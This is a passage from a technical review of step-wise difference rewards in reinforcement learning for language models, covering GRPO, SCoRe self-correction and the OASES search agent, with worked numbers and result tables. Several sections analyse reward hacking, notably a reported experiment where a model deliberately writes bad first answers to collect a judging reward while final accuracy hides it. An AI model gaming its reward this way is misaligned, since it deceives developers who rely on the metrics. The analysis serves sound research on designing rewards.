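Hao, Liu and Mou (2022), in *Teacher Forcing Recovers Reward Functions for Text Generation*, made a similar comparison without a critic. Their step reward comes from a second language model's logits, the raw scores for possible next words before they are converted to probabilities, rather than from a difference in overlap. The reward for a word is its logit minus the highest logit among the possible words after it. Summed over a response, the rewards equal the first word's logit minus a penalty for every later word that was not the second model's highest-scoring option. The reward doesn't require a reference answer, so Hao and colleagues could train on inputs that had none.

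They compared giving these rewards word by word with giving their sum at the last word, and did the same for a reward from a model that had learned to predict BLEU. The tasks were replying in a dialogue and paraphrasing a question. For paraphrasing, they used iBLEU, which subtracts a penalty for copying the input.

| Reward | Payment | Dialogue, BLEU-2 | Dialogue, BLEU-4 | Paraphrase, iBLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
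| From logits | At the end | 9.75 | 3.99 | 23.63 |
| From logits | Per word | 11.02 | 4.30 | 23.78 |
| Predicted BLEU | At the end | 9.45 | 3.73 | 23.27 |
| Predicted BLEU | Per word | 10.34 | 4.18 | 23.27 |

In dialogue, giving the reward word by word worked better than giving the same total at the end, both with the logit reward and with predicted BLEU. In paraphrasing, it added 0.15 with the logit reward and nothing with predicted BLEU. The dialogue model scored 8.96 BLEU-2 before reinforcement learning, and the logit reward improved that by 0.79 when given at the end and by 2.06 when given word by word.

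Rewarding each word differs from giving the whole reward at the end only by a baseline, because each word's weight excludes the reward already given for earlier words. The benefit in dialogue therefore seems to come from less noise. It may have appeared there and not in the 2018 translation experiments because Hao and colleagues sampled from an older copy of the policy to get more varied responses.

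Hao and colleagues also limited rewards to between −1 and 1, which is another possible explanation. If they applied the limit each time a reward was given, it would have cut a large summed reward more often than the small individual ones, and the totals would not have been identical.

*What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison using language-model agents. Two agents with private information have to agree on a plan, such as which of two colleagues will present to a client. A rule-based check of the plan and a judge model's check of the conversation give a final reward of up to 1. After each turn, the training program also prompts the agent for the plan it would record at that point. A plan that works contributes 0.25 to a potential, and a comparison with a parallel conversation in which one private fact is different contributes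 a smaller amount. Each turn's reward includes the change in potential. Because the potential is zero at the start and the end, the total equals the final reward. In the paper's example, rewards of 0, 0 and 1 become 0.25, 0.10 and 0.65.

Kang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, using PPO with λ = 0.95. The agent succeeded in 60 of 240 test tasks (25.0%) with the reward at the end and in 68 (28.3%) with the reward in steps. When they kept the step amounts but shuffled them between turns, it succeeded in 63. So it seems to matter which turn gets which amount, not just that some of the reward comes early. But these differences are small for a single training run, since each success rate has a sampling error of about 3 percentage points. The step version also used extra computation to obtain the tentative plans. Removing the step rewards from Zhang and colleagues' search agents,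 which were also trained with PPO, lowered F1 on all three benchmarks tested.

Some ways of dividing up a total can distort training. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) includes a baseline method in which a judge model reads the conversation and splits the final reward between the turns. Suppose a two-turn conversation always earns 1. The judge gives the second turn 0.5 if it is long and 0.1 if it is short, and the first turn gets the rest. Training would then favour long replies in the second turn because their reward-to-go is higher, even though the total is the same. The difference reward avoids this because the rewards for all earlier steps are fixed before the model takes the next step.

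### When nothing changes

Basic GRPO computes one advantage from each response's total reward and gives it to every token in that response. With difference rewards, that total is M_T − M_0. If all attempts at a question start from the same answer, they have the same M_0, so subtracting the group mean removes it.

Suppose four attempts start at 0.2 and finish at 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. The final-answer rewards have a mean of 0.5. The summed difference rewards are 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0, with a mean of 0.3. In both cases the attempts differ from the mean by 0.3, 0.1, −0.1 and −0.3, and the standard deviation is 0.22, so the advantages are 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Every update is therefore identical, not just the average one. A developer who scores the intermediate answers and sums the differences in this way uses extra computation for no benefit.

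To use step rewards, the algorithm has to give different steps different weights. *RREDCoT* (2026) does this for segments of a model's written reasoning by giving each token a share of the reward, and reports larger improvements than with GRPO. The shares must add up to 1 to preserve the total. According to the paper, several GRPO variants break this rule and so change which policy is best.

*Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Fine-Grained Reward Structure* (Wei, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of computing advantages in GRPO for an agent that searches once and then answers. The agent earns up to 0.2 for a working tool call and up to 0.5 for the search result, plus rewards for the format and correctness of its answer. One version adds up all the rewards and gives both turns the same advantage. The other normalises the search rewards and the answer rewards separately,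 then uses both for the search turn's advantage and only the answer rewards for the answer turn's. Exact match on validation questions was 0.33 with summed rewards and 0.50 with separate ones.

This gap is much larger than any in the comparisons above, but it doesn't measure the effect of timing alone. Normalising the two kinds of reward separately also changes how much each one counts. The search rewards are also bonuses that no later reward cancels, so even the merged total is not the score of the final answer.

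## The starting score and the payment for the final answer

The intermediate scores cancel in the undiscounted sum, leaving M_T − M_0. Both terms can still change the objective. The final score, M_T, can change it if the program also rewards the final answer separately on a different metric, and the starting score, M_0, can change it if the model being trained writes the starting answer.

### Paying for the final answer twice

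Developers can keep a reward for the final answer and add the differences on top with a weight α, as Zhang and colleagues do for their search agents. If both rewards use the same overlap score, the undiscounted return is

M_T + α(M_T − M_0) = (1 + α)M_T − αM_0

In the running example, the scores are 0.2, 0.8, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8. With α = 0.5, the total reward is 0.8 + 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 1.1, which equals 1.5 × 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.2. If the starting score is fixed, the total is the final-answer reward multiplied by 1.5 and shifted by a constant, so all policies rank in the same order as they do under the final-answer reward alone.

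The larger scale matters only if something else competes with the overlap score. Many training procedures subtract a KL penalty, which grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those of a fixed reference model. At α = 1 the overlap score counts double, so a penalty with an unchanged weight restrains the model half as much. The same goes for a format bonus or a charge per search. (GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which removes the extra factor if the overlap score is the only reward in the sum.)

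The weight α also determines how much of the previous score each update subtracts. The reward-to-go from step t is

(1 + α)M_T − αM_{t−1} = (1 + α) × [M_T − α/(1 + α) × M_{t−1}]

The bracket equals the final-answer reward at α = 0, subtracts half of the previous score at α = 1, and approaches the difference reward as α grows. For the hypothetical agent from the previous section that builds on its answer, the variance is 0.05 with the final-answer reward, 0.02 with the bracket at α = 1, and 0.01 with the difference reward. For the agent that starts afresh, the corresponding variances are 0.05, 0.06 and 0.09. A moderate α is therefore a compromise for a developer who doesn't know how well the current score predicts the final one.

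### When the two payments use different metrics

If the final answer is scored with metric N and the step rewards are α times the changes in another metric M, the return is N_T + α(M_T − M_0). This return depends on M_T as well as N_T, so the best policy may have a higher M_T and a lower N_T than one that maximises N_T alone.

*Learning to Translate in Real-time with Neural Machine Translation* (Gu, Neubig and colleagues, 2016) uses a reward of this kind for simultaneous translation, which begins before the speaker has finished the sentence. A translation system with fixed parameters proposes the next word from the source words it has received so far. A small agent is trained to either accept that word (WRITE) or wait for one more source word (READ).

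BLEU is BP × P, where BP is the brevity penalty and P is the precision part. The reward for each action before the last is the change in P, computed with smoothing. A READ adds no word, so its reward is 0. The reward for the last action is the full BLEU score. Gu and colleagues apply the brevity penalty only at the end because it would heavily penalise partial translations. For example, with a 19-word reference, the penalty for the first five words of a translation is e^(1 − 19/5), or about 0.06.

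Counting the empty text as 0, the rewards for translation quality add up to

P_{T−1} + BP × P_T

The last action normally writes only the end-of-sentence marker, so P_{T−1} and P_T are almost equal and the sum is close to (1 + BP) × P. Precision counts about twice and brevity once. Two possible translations of a sentence with a 19-word reference show the effect:

| | 19 words | 14 words |
|---|---|---|
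| Precision part, P | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Brevity penalty, BP | 1 | 0.70 |
| BLEU | 0.40 | 0.385 |
| Sum of quality rewards | 0.80 | 0.935 |

The full-length translation has the higher BLEU score, but the short one receives more reward. The agent doesn't choose the words, but it has some influence over the length, because the translation ends when the agent accepts an end-of-sentence marker.

The objective changes because the last reward does not subtract the previous potential, P_{T−1}, as a final potential of zero requires. If the last action earned BP × P_T − P_{T−1}, the rewards would add up to the BLEU score of the finished translation. Leaving the brevity penalty out of the intermediate scores is not the cause, because any potential would cancel with that subtraction, including one that ignores length.

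The agent is also penalised for delay, and the double counting gives quality more weight relative to those penalties. Gu and colleagues adjusted the penalty weights for each language pair, which can correct the overall balance but not the bias towards precision. Their method still worked in training on English to Russian, where BLEU rose under every delay target they set and the delay moved close to the target. Caglayan, Ive and colleagues (2020), in *Simultaneous Machine Translation with Visual Context*, had less success with the same approach. They found no settings that were stable for both English-German and English-French, and dropped reinforcement learning from their main experiments. They do not link this to the double counting.

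### Keeping a progress score on purpose

As described above, Hu and colleagues' *Tev* keeps the end term so that groups of failed attempts still differ in reward. Its return is

R = pass + λΦ(s_T)

where pass is the strict checker's reward of 1 or 0, Φ(s_T) is the progress at the end, and λ is 0.25.

To check how often the problem with failed groups arises, Hu and colleagues had a 27-billion-parameter model attempt 12 versions of the data-warehouse task eight times each, both before and after training. None of the 192 attempts passed, so the checker alone would have provided no training signal in any of the 24 groups, but progress varied within every group. One of the trained model's attempts completed the warehouse but never submitted it, so it received 0.25 instead of 1.25.

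To see when the progress term reverses a preference, let p be a policy's chance of passing and f the average final progress of its failed attempts. A pass always comes with full progress, so the average return is

p(1 + λ) + (1 − p)λf

The less successful policy gains the most from the second term if its failures end almost complete (f near 1) while the better policy's failures end with nothing (f = 0). Let p_1 be the lower success rate and p_2 the higher one. Comparing the two returns in this extreme case shows that a reversal requires

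p_2 − p_1 < λ(1 − p_1) / (1 + λ)

At λ = 0.25, the right-hand side is 0.2 (the 20-point limit mentioned earlier) for a policy that never passes and 0.1 for one that passes half the time.

A larger λ makes the reversals more serious. Suppose λ = 0.5. A policy that passes 20% of the time and otherwise makes no progress earns an average of 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.30. A policy that never passes but always reaches a progress of 0.9 earns 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, so training favours the policy that never completes the task. At λ = 0.25, the first policy earns 0.25 and the second earns 0.225, which is the right order. The order changes at λ = 2/7, or about 0.29.

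The range in which reversals can occur is widest when success is rare, which is also when the progress term is most needed. The untrained 27-billion-parameter model solved about 3% of the training tasks, so at first almost any two policies that training compares will lie within the range. Hu and colleagues respond that they report success under the strict checker, where a harmful distortion would show up. They also trained a 9-billion-parameter model on the same tasks with different rewards and tested it on 18 computing and mathematics tasks from the benchmark Agents' Last Exam, with five attempts at each:

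| Training reward | Mean score | Attempts fully solved | Tasks solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Checker only | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Checker and level of progress after each turn | 0.29 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Checker and change in progress after each turn | 0.29 | 0.07 | 0.11 |

Rewarding changes in progress raised the mean score by 0.04. The evidence on full solutions is much weaker, because 0.06 and 0.11 in the last column are one and two tasks out of 18. These results are roughly what one would expect from a reward for partial completion, and there is no sign that it reduced success. Training steps also took fewer GPU-hours, 9.0 compared with 16.7 for the checker alone, probably because the procedure discards groups with identical rewards and has to replace them. Rewarding the level of progress did as well on the mean score, but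 more attempts ran out of space before submitting, since an agent that stays in a good state collects the same reward every turn.

The 27-billion-parameter model improved more clearly. It fully solved the task in 16% of attempts on the same benchmark, up from 12%, and in 10% of attempts on a set of harder terminal tasks, up from 4%. Those gains come from the new training tasks and the reward together.

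The same reversal can happen with overlap scores if the final answer is rewarded for exact match and the steps for changes in token F1. Suppose the reference is "Warsaw, Poland", the F1 changes have a weight of 0.5, and the starting score is 0. An agent that always answers "Warsaw" never gets an exact match, but earns 0.5 × 0.67 = 0.33. An agent that gives the full reference answer 20% of the time, and otherwise gives an answer that shares no words with it, earns 0.2 × (1 + 0.5) = 0.30 on average. Training would favour the agent that is never exactly right. This is a problem if the developer cares about exact match, but may not be if they chose it only because it is easy to compute.

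### A first answer that earns nothing

The starting score is harmless as long as training can't change it. Now suppose the model writes a first answer a_1 and then revises it, and the program starts paying only with the first revision. The rewards add up to

(M_2 − M_1) + … + (M_T − M_{T−1}) = M_T − M_1

The model now controls both terms, and lowering M_1 earns as much as raising M_T. In the Warsaw example, a model that first answers "Warsaw" (0.67) and then "Warsaw, Poland" (1) earns 0.33. If it first answers "Paris, France" (0) and then gives the user the same final answer, it earns 1.

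The final answer can also get worse. A poor draft may mislead the revision, but the loss only has to be smaller than the fall in the draft's score. Compare two policies by their average scores:

| | Careful first answer | Spoiled first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the first answer | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Score of the final answer | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Return measured from the first answer | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Return measured from an empty answer | 0.9 | 0.7 |

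The last row shows how to fix this. If a_0 is an empty text with a score of 0, the first answer earns M_1 − 0, a later reward subtracts M_1, and the total is M_T. Making the first answer worse then lowers the first reward by exactly as much as it raises later rewards. Any constant would work in place of 0, such as the score of a fixed draft from another model.

A separate reward for the final answer reduces the incentive to spoil the first answer but doesn't remove it. The return becomes (1 + α)M_T − αM_1, so spoiling the first answer raises the return if the final score falls by less than α/(1 + α) times the fall in the first score. In the table, spoiling lowers the first score by 0.5 and the final score by 0.2. At α = 1, the final score can fall by up to 0.25 before spoiling stops being worthwhile, so the spoiled policy still has the higher return, 1.3 against 1.2. At α = 0.5 that limit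 is 0.17, and the careful policy has the higher return, 1.05 against 1.00.

How subtracting the first answer's score affects an update depends on which words receive the reward. That score is already known when a revision is written, so for the revision's words it is a harmless baseline. The first answer's words determine the score, so for them it is not a baseline, and a weight of M_T − M_1 pushes them towards a lower first score. Measuring from the empty answer changes their weight to M_T and leaves the weights on the revisions unchanged.

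Basic GRPO can't make this distinction because it gives every token in a response the same advantage. Suppose two attempts at a question both end with an answer that scores 0.8, but their first answers scored 0.6 and 0.1. Their returns are 0.2 and 0.7, with a mean of 0.45. The attempt with the better first answer gets a negative advantage, which also makes its equally good final answer less likely.

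### A separate writer for the draft

One way to keep the first answer's score out of the first answer's own update is to let another part of the system write the draft. Nema, Mohankumar and colleagues (2019), in *Let's Ask Again*, did this for a model that writes a question from a passage and a given answer. A preliminary decoder, a network that produces text word by word, writes a draft question. A refinement decoder reads the draft and the passage and writes the final version. After ordinary training on reference questions, Nema and colleagues continued training with the weight

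r(final question) − r(draft)

on the log-probabilities of the refinement decoder's words. The score r was either BLEU or a measure of answerability, which checks whether the question contains the names, question word and other important words it needs. No word of the draft receives this weight, so the update contains no push towards a worse draft.

The separation is incomplete because the two decoders share the network that reads the passage and the layer that turns internal values into words. An update to the revision can therefore also change the draft. This sharing seems to have helped in ordinary training. The draft scored 17.59 BLEU when the two decoders shared these parts but the refinement decoder could not see the draft, against 16.84 for a model with one decoder.

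The reward improved automatic scores only slightly. BLEU rose from 18.37 to 18.52 on SQuAD questions written from single sentences, and by between 0.12 and 0.37 on three other datasets. When answerability was the reward, the answerability score rose from 36.9 to 37.5. Human annotators noticed more of a difference, preferring the rewarded model's questions 67% of the time for fluency and 70% for answerability across 200 samples. Nema and colleagues compared the rewarded model with one trained without reinforcement learning, so these figures do not measure the effect of using the draft's score as a baseline.

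### A bonus for correcting oneself

When one model writes both answers, the developer has to separate the two updates in another way. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) used a method called SCoRe to train Gemini models to correct themselves. The model attempts a maths problem or writes a program, then receives a fixed instruction saying there might be an error, and answers again. The first attempt receives a reward r_1 and the second a reward r_2, each 1 if the attempt is right and 0 if it is wrong, but the structure is the same as with overlap scores.

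The problem they wanted to solve was the reverse of a spoiled first answer. When they rewarded only the second attempt, both attempts improved but the gap between them did not, because the model learned to give its best answer at once and then leave it alone. On the training problems this earns as much as real correction. They therefore added a bonus of α(r_2 − r_1) to the second attempt's reward, with α = 10:

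| First attempt | Second attempt | Reward for the first | Reward for the second | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Wrong | Right | 0 | 11 | 11 |
| Right | Wrong | 1 | −10 | −9 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the bonus included, the rewards for the two attempts sum to (1 − α)r_1 + (1 + α)r_2, or −9r_1 + 11r_2 when α = 10. If the words of the first attempt were rewarded with this sum, training would strongly favour wrong first answers. Kumar and colleagues avoid this by weighting each attempt only by its own reward, which is equivalent to a discount factor of 0 between the attempts. The first attempt's words therefore receive no bonus, only a reward of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

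When the model writes its second attempt, r_1 is already fixed, so the second term in 11r_2 − 10r_1 is a baseline, and the average update is the same as with a reward of 11r_2. A right second attempt therefore earns 11 more than a wrong one, whether the first attempt was right or wrong. This means the bonus doesn't favour correcting a wrong answer over keeping a right one, although Kumar and colleagues describe it as emphasising changes between right and wrong. Apart from noise, α changes only how much the second attempt counts relative to the first attempt and to the KL penalty.

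SCoRe has two further safeguards for the first attempt. Training begins with a stage that rewards only the second attempt and uses a strong KL penalty to keep the first close to the original model's. The penalty's weight is 0.1 for maths, ten times the ordinary weight, and 0.25 for programming. The next stage introduces the bonus and also rewards the first attempt for being correct.

They tested the maths version on 500 problems:

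| Training | First attempt correct | Second attempt correct |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.6% | 41.4% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% |
| SCoRe without the bonus | 60.0% | 62.6% |
| SCoRe without the initial stage | 59.2% | 61.4% |

First-attempt accuracy was the same with and without the bonus, so there is no sign that the bonus weakened first answers. It raised second-attempt accuracy by 1.8 percentage points, or nine problems. In programming, second-attempt accuracy rose from 56.7% to 64.6%, while first-attempt accuracy fell from 53.7% to 52.4%, or two problems out of 164.

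Kumar and colleagues also let later rewards reach the first attempt, with a discount factor of 0.8 and α = 1, and the model still stopped correcting itself. The weight on the first attempt's words was r_1 + 0.8 × (2r_2 − r_1) = 0.2r_1 + 1.6r_2. A right first answer still raised that weight, so the experiment did not test whether a model would spoil its first answers. The factor on r_1 is 1 − γα, which is negative only when γα is above 1. With α = 10 and the same discount, it would have been −7.

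### Evidence that models weaken an unpaid first answer

*PAG* (2025) describes an experiment in which a model had a reason to give bad first answers. The model answers a question, judges whether its answer is right, and revises it if it judged it wrong. In one variant, the first answer earned no reward of its own but was credited with the full reward for judging. The model came to label almost every first answer wrong. According to the paper, this was because it could write an arbitrary first answer, correctly label it wrong, and earn the judging reward. The revision then repaired the answer and final accuracy rose as usual, so a developer who tracked only final accuracy would have missed the problem.

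The cause is the same in that experiment, although its rewards were not differences. Later rewards gave the model a reason to write a bad first answer, and no reward for the first answer itself counteracted this. Abbasloo and Cheng (2026), in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, report that they observed the exploit in their own code. Their model answers a question, writes an argument against its answer, judges that argument and answers again. A correct last answer earns 1, or 2 if the first answer and the one proposed in the opposing argument were both wrong. The doubling alone would give the model a reason to start with a wrong answer.

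Abbasloo and Cheng also give a reward of 1 for a correct first answer and 0.4 for a correct judgement. A model that is right from the start and stays right then gets 1 + 1 + 0.4 = 2.4, the same as one that recovers from two wrong answers (2 + 0.4), so the reward for the first answer exactly offsets the doubling. As a check, they compared accuracy at the same points in training and found that first-answer accuracy did not fall.

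They also trained two open models with their own implementation of SCoRe, again with α = 10. Averaged over nine benchmarks, first-answer accuracy rose from 53.3% to 55.3% for Qwen3-8B and from 27.0% to 32.9% for Gemma-2 9B. Training on single answers alone gave 54.1% and 37.0%. SCoRe therefore improved Gemma's first answers less than single-answer training did, although its results varied widely between three runs, with a standard deviation of 3.7 points. Its first answers were also in an unusable format about 5% of the time, compared with less than 2% for all other answers and methods. The weaker first answers seem to result more from too little training on them than from the model learning to make them worse, since half of the training steps belonged to the initial stage, in which a correct first answer earns no reward.

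Training with SCoRe did not make Qwen3-8B much better at judging when to change an answer. Abbasloo and Cheng gave the trained model correct answers, each with a challenger model's argument for a wrong one. It kept the correct answer 27% of the time with one challenger and 25% with another, compared with 31% and 24% for the original model.

Other rewards for revision avoid the subtraction but can still encourage a wrong first answer. *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) adds an amount that depends on whether the answer was right before and after revision, or 0 if there is no revision. A successful correction receives a positive amount in addition to the final-answer reward, which is all that an unrevised correct response receives. Because training uses GRPO on the whole response, the extra reward also applies to the words of the wrong first answer.

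*Blockwise Advantage Estimation for Multi-Objective RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses a simpler rule in an experiment with two attempts. Each attempt earns 1 if it is correct, and a wrong second attempt earns 0.1 if it differs from the first. Even if the first answer were credited with both rewards, two right answers would earn 2 and a correction only 1, so starting with a wrong answer would never be better. However, the sum of the rewards is no longer the score of the final answer alone. A policy that is right 70% of the time on both attempts averages 1.4 or slightly more, while one that improves from 50% on the first attempt to 80% on the second averages at most 1.32, although its final answers are better.

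## Asking a search agent for an answer at every step

Unlike a partial translation, a search agent's reasoning and queries contain no answer to score, so the intermediate answers have to come from a separate prompt. These answers can therefore differ from the one the agent eventually gives.

### How OASES scores each search

OASES, the method of Zhang and colleagues, saves a search state before the first search and after every search. The first state contains only the question, and each later state adds the agent's latest reasoning, its query and the retrieved passages. OASES then prompts the same model to answer the original question concisely from each state. The first prompt tells the model to rely on its own knowledge, and later prompts also supply the evidence gathered so far. The reward for each search is α times the resulting change in the answer's token F1, with α = 0.5 by default,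 and the reward for the final answer is its full F1.

The intermediate answers never enter the agent's own transcript, so asking for them doesn't affect what the agent does next.

Zhang and colleagues write the scores as γ, but here γ remains the discount factor. M_0 to M_T are the scores of the intermediate answers, and M_final is the score of the final answer. In the Warsaw episode, the intermediate scores were 0, 0.67, 0.40 and 1. The three searches would receive rewards of 0.33, −0.13 and 0.30, and the final answer would receive 1.

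The program also trains the model on the intermediate answers. It treats each answer as a separate short episode, with its F1 as the reward, and uses PPO to update the model on these episodes and the searches together. Zhang and colleagues call this co-training. The model is therefore trained to answer from incomplete evidence, in the states its own searches produce. After training, the agent only searches and answers, so the method adds no computation when the agent is used.

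### The last intermediate answer and the final answer

The rewards for one search episode add up to

M_final + α(M_T − M_0)

Zhang and colleagues derive this sum. If the last intermediate answer scores about the same as the final one, the sum becomes M_final + α(M_final − M_0), which is 2M_final − M_0 at α = 1 and 1.5M_final − 0.5M_0 at their default of α = 0.5. This is the double counting covered in the previous section, and it leaves the ranking of policies unchanged when the starting score is fixed.

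The two scores need not match. Both answers draw on the same evidence, but the agent writes the final answer after further reasoning, while the program samples the last intermediate answer from a different prompt. If that intermediate answer in the Warsaw episode had been just "Warsaw", the third search would have earned 0.13 instead of 0.30. The return would have been 1.33 instead of 1.5 for the same searches and the same correct final answer.

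A mismatch can also give the agent a reason to keep searching. Suppose it already has enough evidence for a perfect final answer, but its intermediate answer scores only 0.5. Another search that raises the intermediate score to 1 earns a reward of 0.25, although the final answer can't improve. Setting the potential to zero at the end of the episode fixes this. Here, that means rewarding the final answer with M_final − αM_T. The return is then M_final − αM_0, so the unnecessary search adds nothing to it. OASES does not subtract αM_T.

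The starting score, M_0, is less of a problem, even though the model being trained writes the first intermediate answer. The only reward for the words of that answer is M_0, so the model is not rewarded for making it worse. For the searches, the term −αM_0 is only a baseline.

### Results against other search agents

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on questions from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA, two datasets whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles. They tested it on these two benchmarks and three others:

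| Benchmark | OASES, F1 | Best other method, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 43.62 | 41.15 |
| HotpotQA | 60.62 | 55.55 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 58.14 | 51.71 |
| Bamboogle | 56.99 | 54.62 |
| MuSiQue | 30.73 | 27.74 |
| Average | 50.02 | 45.94 |

R1-Searcher, which learns only from final results, was the best other method on average. OASES also led on exact match, averaging 37.46 against 34.21. With smaller models, its average F1 was 45.97 against 43.29 at 3 billion parameters, and 42.55 against 22.84 at 1.5 billion.

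Much of the lead over other methods does not come from the step rewards. When Zhang and colleagues removed both the difference rewards and the training on intermediate answers, their agent still scored 58.42 on HotpotQA, 2.87 points above R1-Searcher. That is more than half of the full method's lead there. They used published versions of the other agents where these existed, so training data and settings may differ.

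Such differences can matter more than the reward. In *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026) found that a widely used Wikipedia corpus lacked the evidence for 3,321 of their 9,000 training questions. Adding the missing articles to the corpus for training raised exact match by 2 to 6 points, more than the gaps between the four training methods they compared.

### Difference rewards with and without a trained evaluator

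Zhang and colleagues' ablation, which removes parts of their method, is a fairer test of the step rewards. Here, "evaluator" means whichever model writes the intermediate answers.

| Evaluator | Difference rewards | HotpotQA, F1 | 2WikiMultihopQA, F1 | MuSiQue, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy, co-trained | Yes | 60.62 | 59.69 | 30.73 |
| Current policy, co-trained | No | 58.80 | 58.64 | 27.62 |
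| None | No | 58.42 | 58.00 | 28.79 |
| Current policy, not co-trained | Yes | 57.16 | 57.81 | 27.46 |
| Frozen Qwen, 7B | Yes | 57.65 | 57.93 | 27.88 |
| Frozen Qwen, 14B | Yes | 57.57 | 58.85 | 26.93 |
| Frozen Qwen, 32B | Yes | 57.11 | 58.51 | 28.05 |
| Frozen GPT-4o | Yes | 57.38 | 58.82 | 28.24 |

With co-training, difference rewards raised F1 by 1.82 on HotpotQA, 1.05 on 2WikiMultihopQA and 3.11 on MuSiQue. Without co-training, rewards from each of the five evaluators led to lower F1 on HotpotQA (57.11 to 57.65) and MuSiQue than using no step rewards. On 2WikiMultihopQA, rewards from the three larger evaluators led to slightly higher F1.

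Each figure appears to come from a single run, and Zhang and colleagues did no significance tests. The 2WikiMultihopQA results are especially weak evidence, because the full method scores 59.69 in the ablation but 58.14 in the main results. With the lower figure, the variant without difference rewards would outscore the full method. On the other two benchmarks, the pattern is consistent across evaluators, but all five comparisons share the same two reference runs.

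In a separate test on 2WikiMultihopQA, every positive value of α gave a better score than α = 0. The best value was 0.6 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.2 for a 14-billion-parameter model.

Noise is one possible reason why extra feedback would make an agent worse. An evaluator that often answers wrongly despite good evidence, or guesses correctly without it, gives rewards that have little to do with the quality of the search. But if noise were the whole explanation, a stronger evaluator should help, and GPT-4o did no better as the evaluator on HotpotQA than the frozen 7-billion-parameter model.

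Zhang and colleagues blame a mismatch between the evaluator and the policy. The leftover term αM_T makes this explanation concrete because, with GPT-4o as evaluator, it gives the agent extra reward for evidence from which GPT-4o can answer, whether or not the agent can. Noise makes the updates less precise, but this extra reward changes what the agent is trained to do. Subtracting αM_T at the end would separate the two explanations, but the ablation doesn't test this.

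Co-training may reduce both problems. Zhang and colleagues tracked the F1 of intermediate answers during training, and the co-trained evaluator scored highest at every stage. Its lead was largest after the first search, when the agent typically has only some of the evidence. Before any search there is little evidence, and after two searches there is often enough for any of the evaluators.

### A correct final answer after three wrong intermediate ones

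Zhang and colleagues give an example of how badly an evaluator without co-training can fail. They had trained this model only to search. The question is about the first use of the East Sitting Hall in the White House, and the reference answer is "reception room".

| State | Intermediate answer | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | "Congress held its first full session" | 0 |
| After a search that identifies the White House | "1792" | 0 |
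| After a search that finds the hall's first use | "2,161,000" | 0 |

The second answer is a date from a passage about the building's construction. The third is a population figure that the model copied from an example in its prompt, although the evidence by then contained the correct answer. The agent then gave "reception room" as its final answer and scored 1.

Both searches receive a difference reward of 0, including the one that found the answer. The agent still learns from the final-answer reward of 1. If the last intermediate answer had been correct, the second search would have earned another 0.5 and the return would have been 1.5. The evaluator's mistake therefore reduces the return of a successful episode by a third, even though the searches and final answer were just as good.

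### The score of a state is random

In the shaping theorem, the potential is a fixed function of the state. In OASES, the model samples the intermediate answer, so the same state can score 1 one time and 0 the next. The average score over the answers the model might give is a fixed function of the state, and a single sample is an unbiased but noisy estimate of it.

OASES samples one answer per state and uses its score in both neighbouring rewards, so the intermediate scores can still cancel even though the answers are random. If it sampled a new answer for each use, the two scores would generally differ, and every intermediate state would add some noise to the return.

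The evaluator also changes during training, so the same state gets a different average score later. *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2012) extends the theorem to potentials that change over time, provided that the value subtracted when the agent leaves a state is the same one that was added when it arrived. Reusing the sampled score meets this condition.

The noise does affect individual updates. Suppose the intermediate answer is right 30% of the time before a search and 60% of the time after it, and scores 1 if right and 0 if wrong. The search is clearly useful, with a true improvement of 0.30. With one sample before and one after, the measured change is

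- positive with probability 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42
- zero with probability 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.46
- negative with probability 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12

So the useful search gets a positive difference reward less than half the time.

Averaging the scores of K answers per state divides the variance by K. The table shows the standard deviation of the measured change in this example. It also shows the share of generated tokens that the intermediate answers would take up, based on token counts that Zhang and colleagues measured near the end of training. At that point, a question needed about 1,042 tokens for the search episode and 183 for the intermediate answers (2.76 answers of 66 tokens each).

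| Answers per state | Standard deviation (true change 0.30) | Tokens for intermediate answers | Share of all generated tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 183 | 15% |
| 4 | 0.34 | 732 | 41% |
| 8 | 0.24 | 1,464 | 58% |
| 32 | 0.12 | 5,857 | 85% |

The first row counts the tokens OASES actually generates. It leaves out the computation needed to read the evidence for each answer and to train on the answers. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the method slows training.

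A few sampled answers per state would probably be enough. If the agent in the example makes only this one search and its final answer is also right 60% of the time, the variance of the final score, given the evidence, is 0.24. With α = 0.5, the two intermediate scores add 0.25 × (0.21 + 0.24) = 0.11 to the variance of the search's weight. Sampling four answers per state would reduce that to 0.03, and most of the remaining variance would then come from the final score.

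Other researchers already average this way. *Same Trajectory, Different Knowledge* (2026) samples 32 conclusions per state to measure how often a search agent would be right at that point. *Promoting Efficient Reasoning with Verifiable Stepwise Reward* (2025) rewards reasoning steps with the change in average accuracy. Because accuracy often stays flat for several steps, that method also credits earlier steps with a discounted share of a later change. It can therefore reward the same improvement more than once.

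Averaging cannot correct a systematic error. If the model copies the population figure from its prompt nearly every time, the average score of 32 answers is still close to 0. Using the model's most probable answer instead of a sample would remove the randomness but could hide progress. A search that raises the chance of a right answer from 10% to 40% gets no reward if a wrong answer is still the most probable one.

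### Scoring a state without sampling an answer

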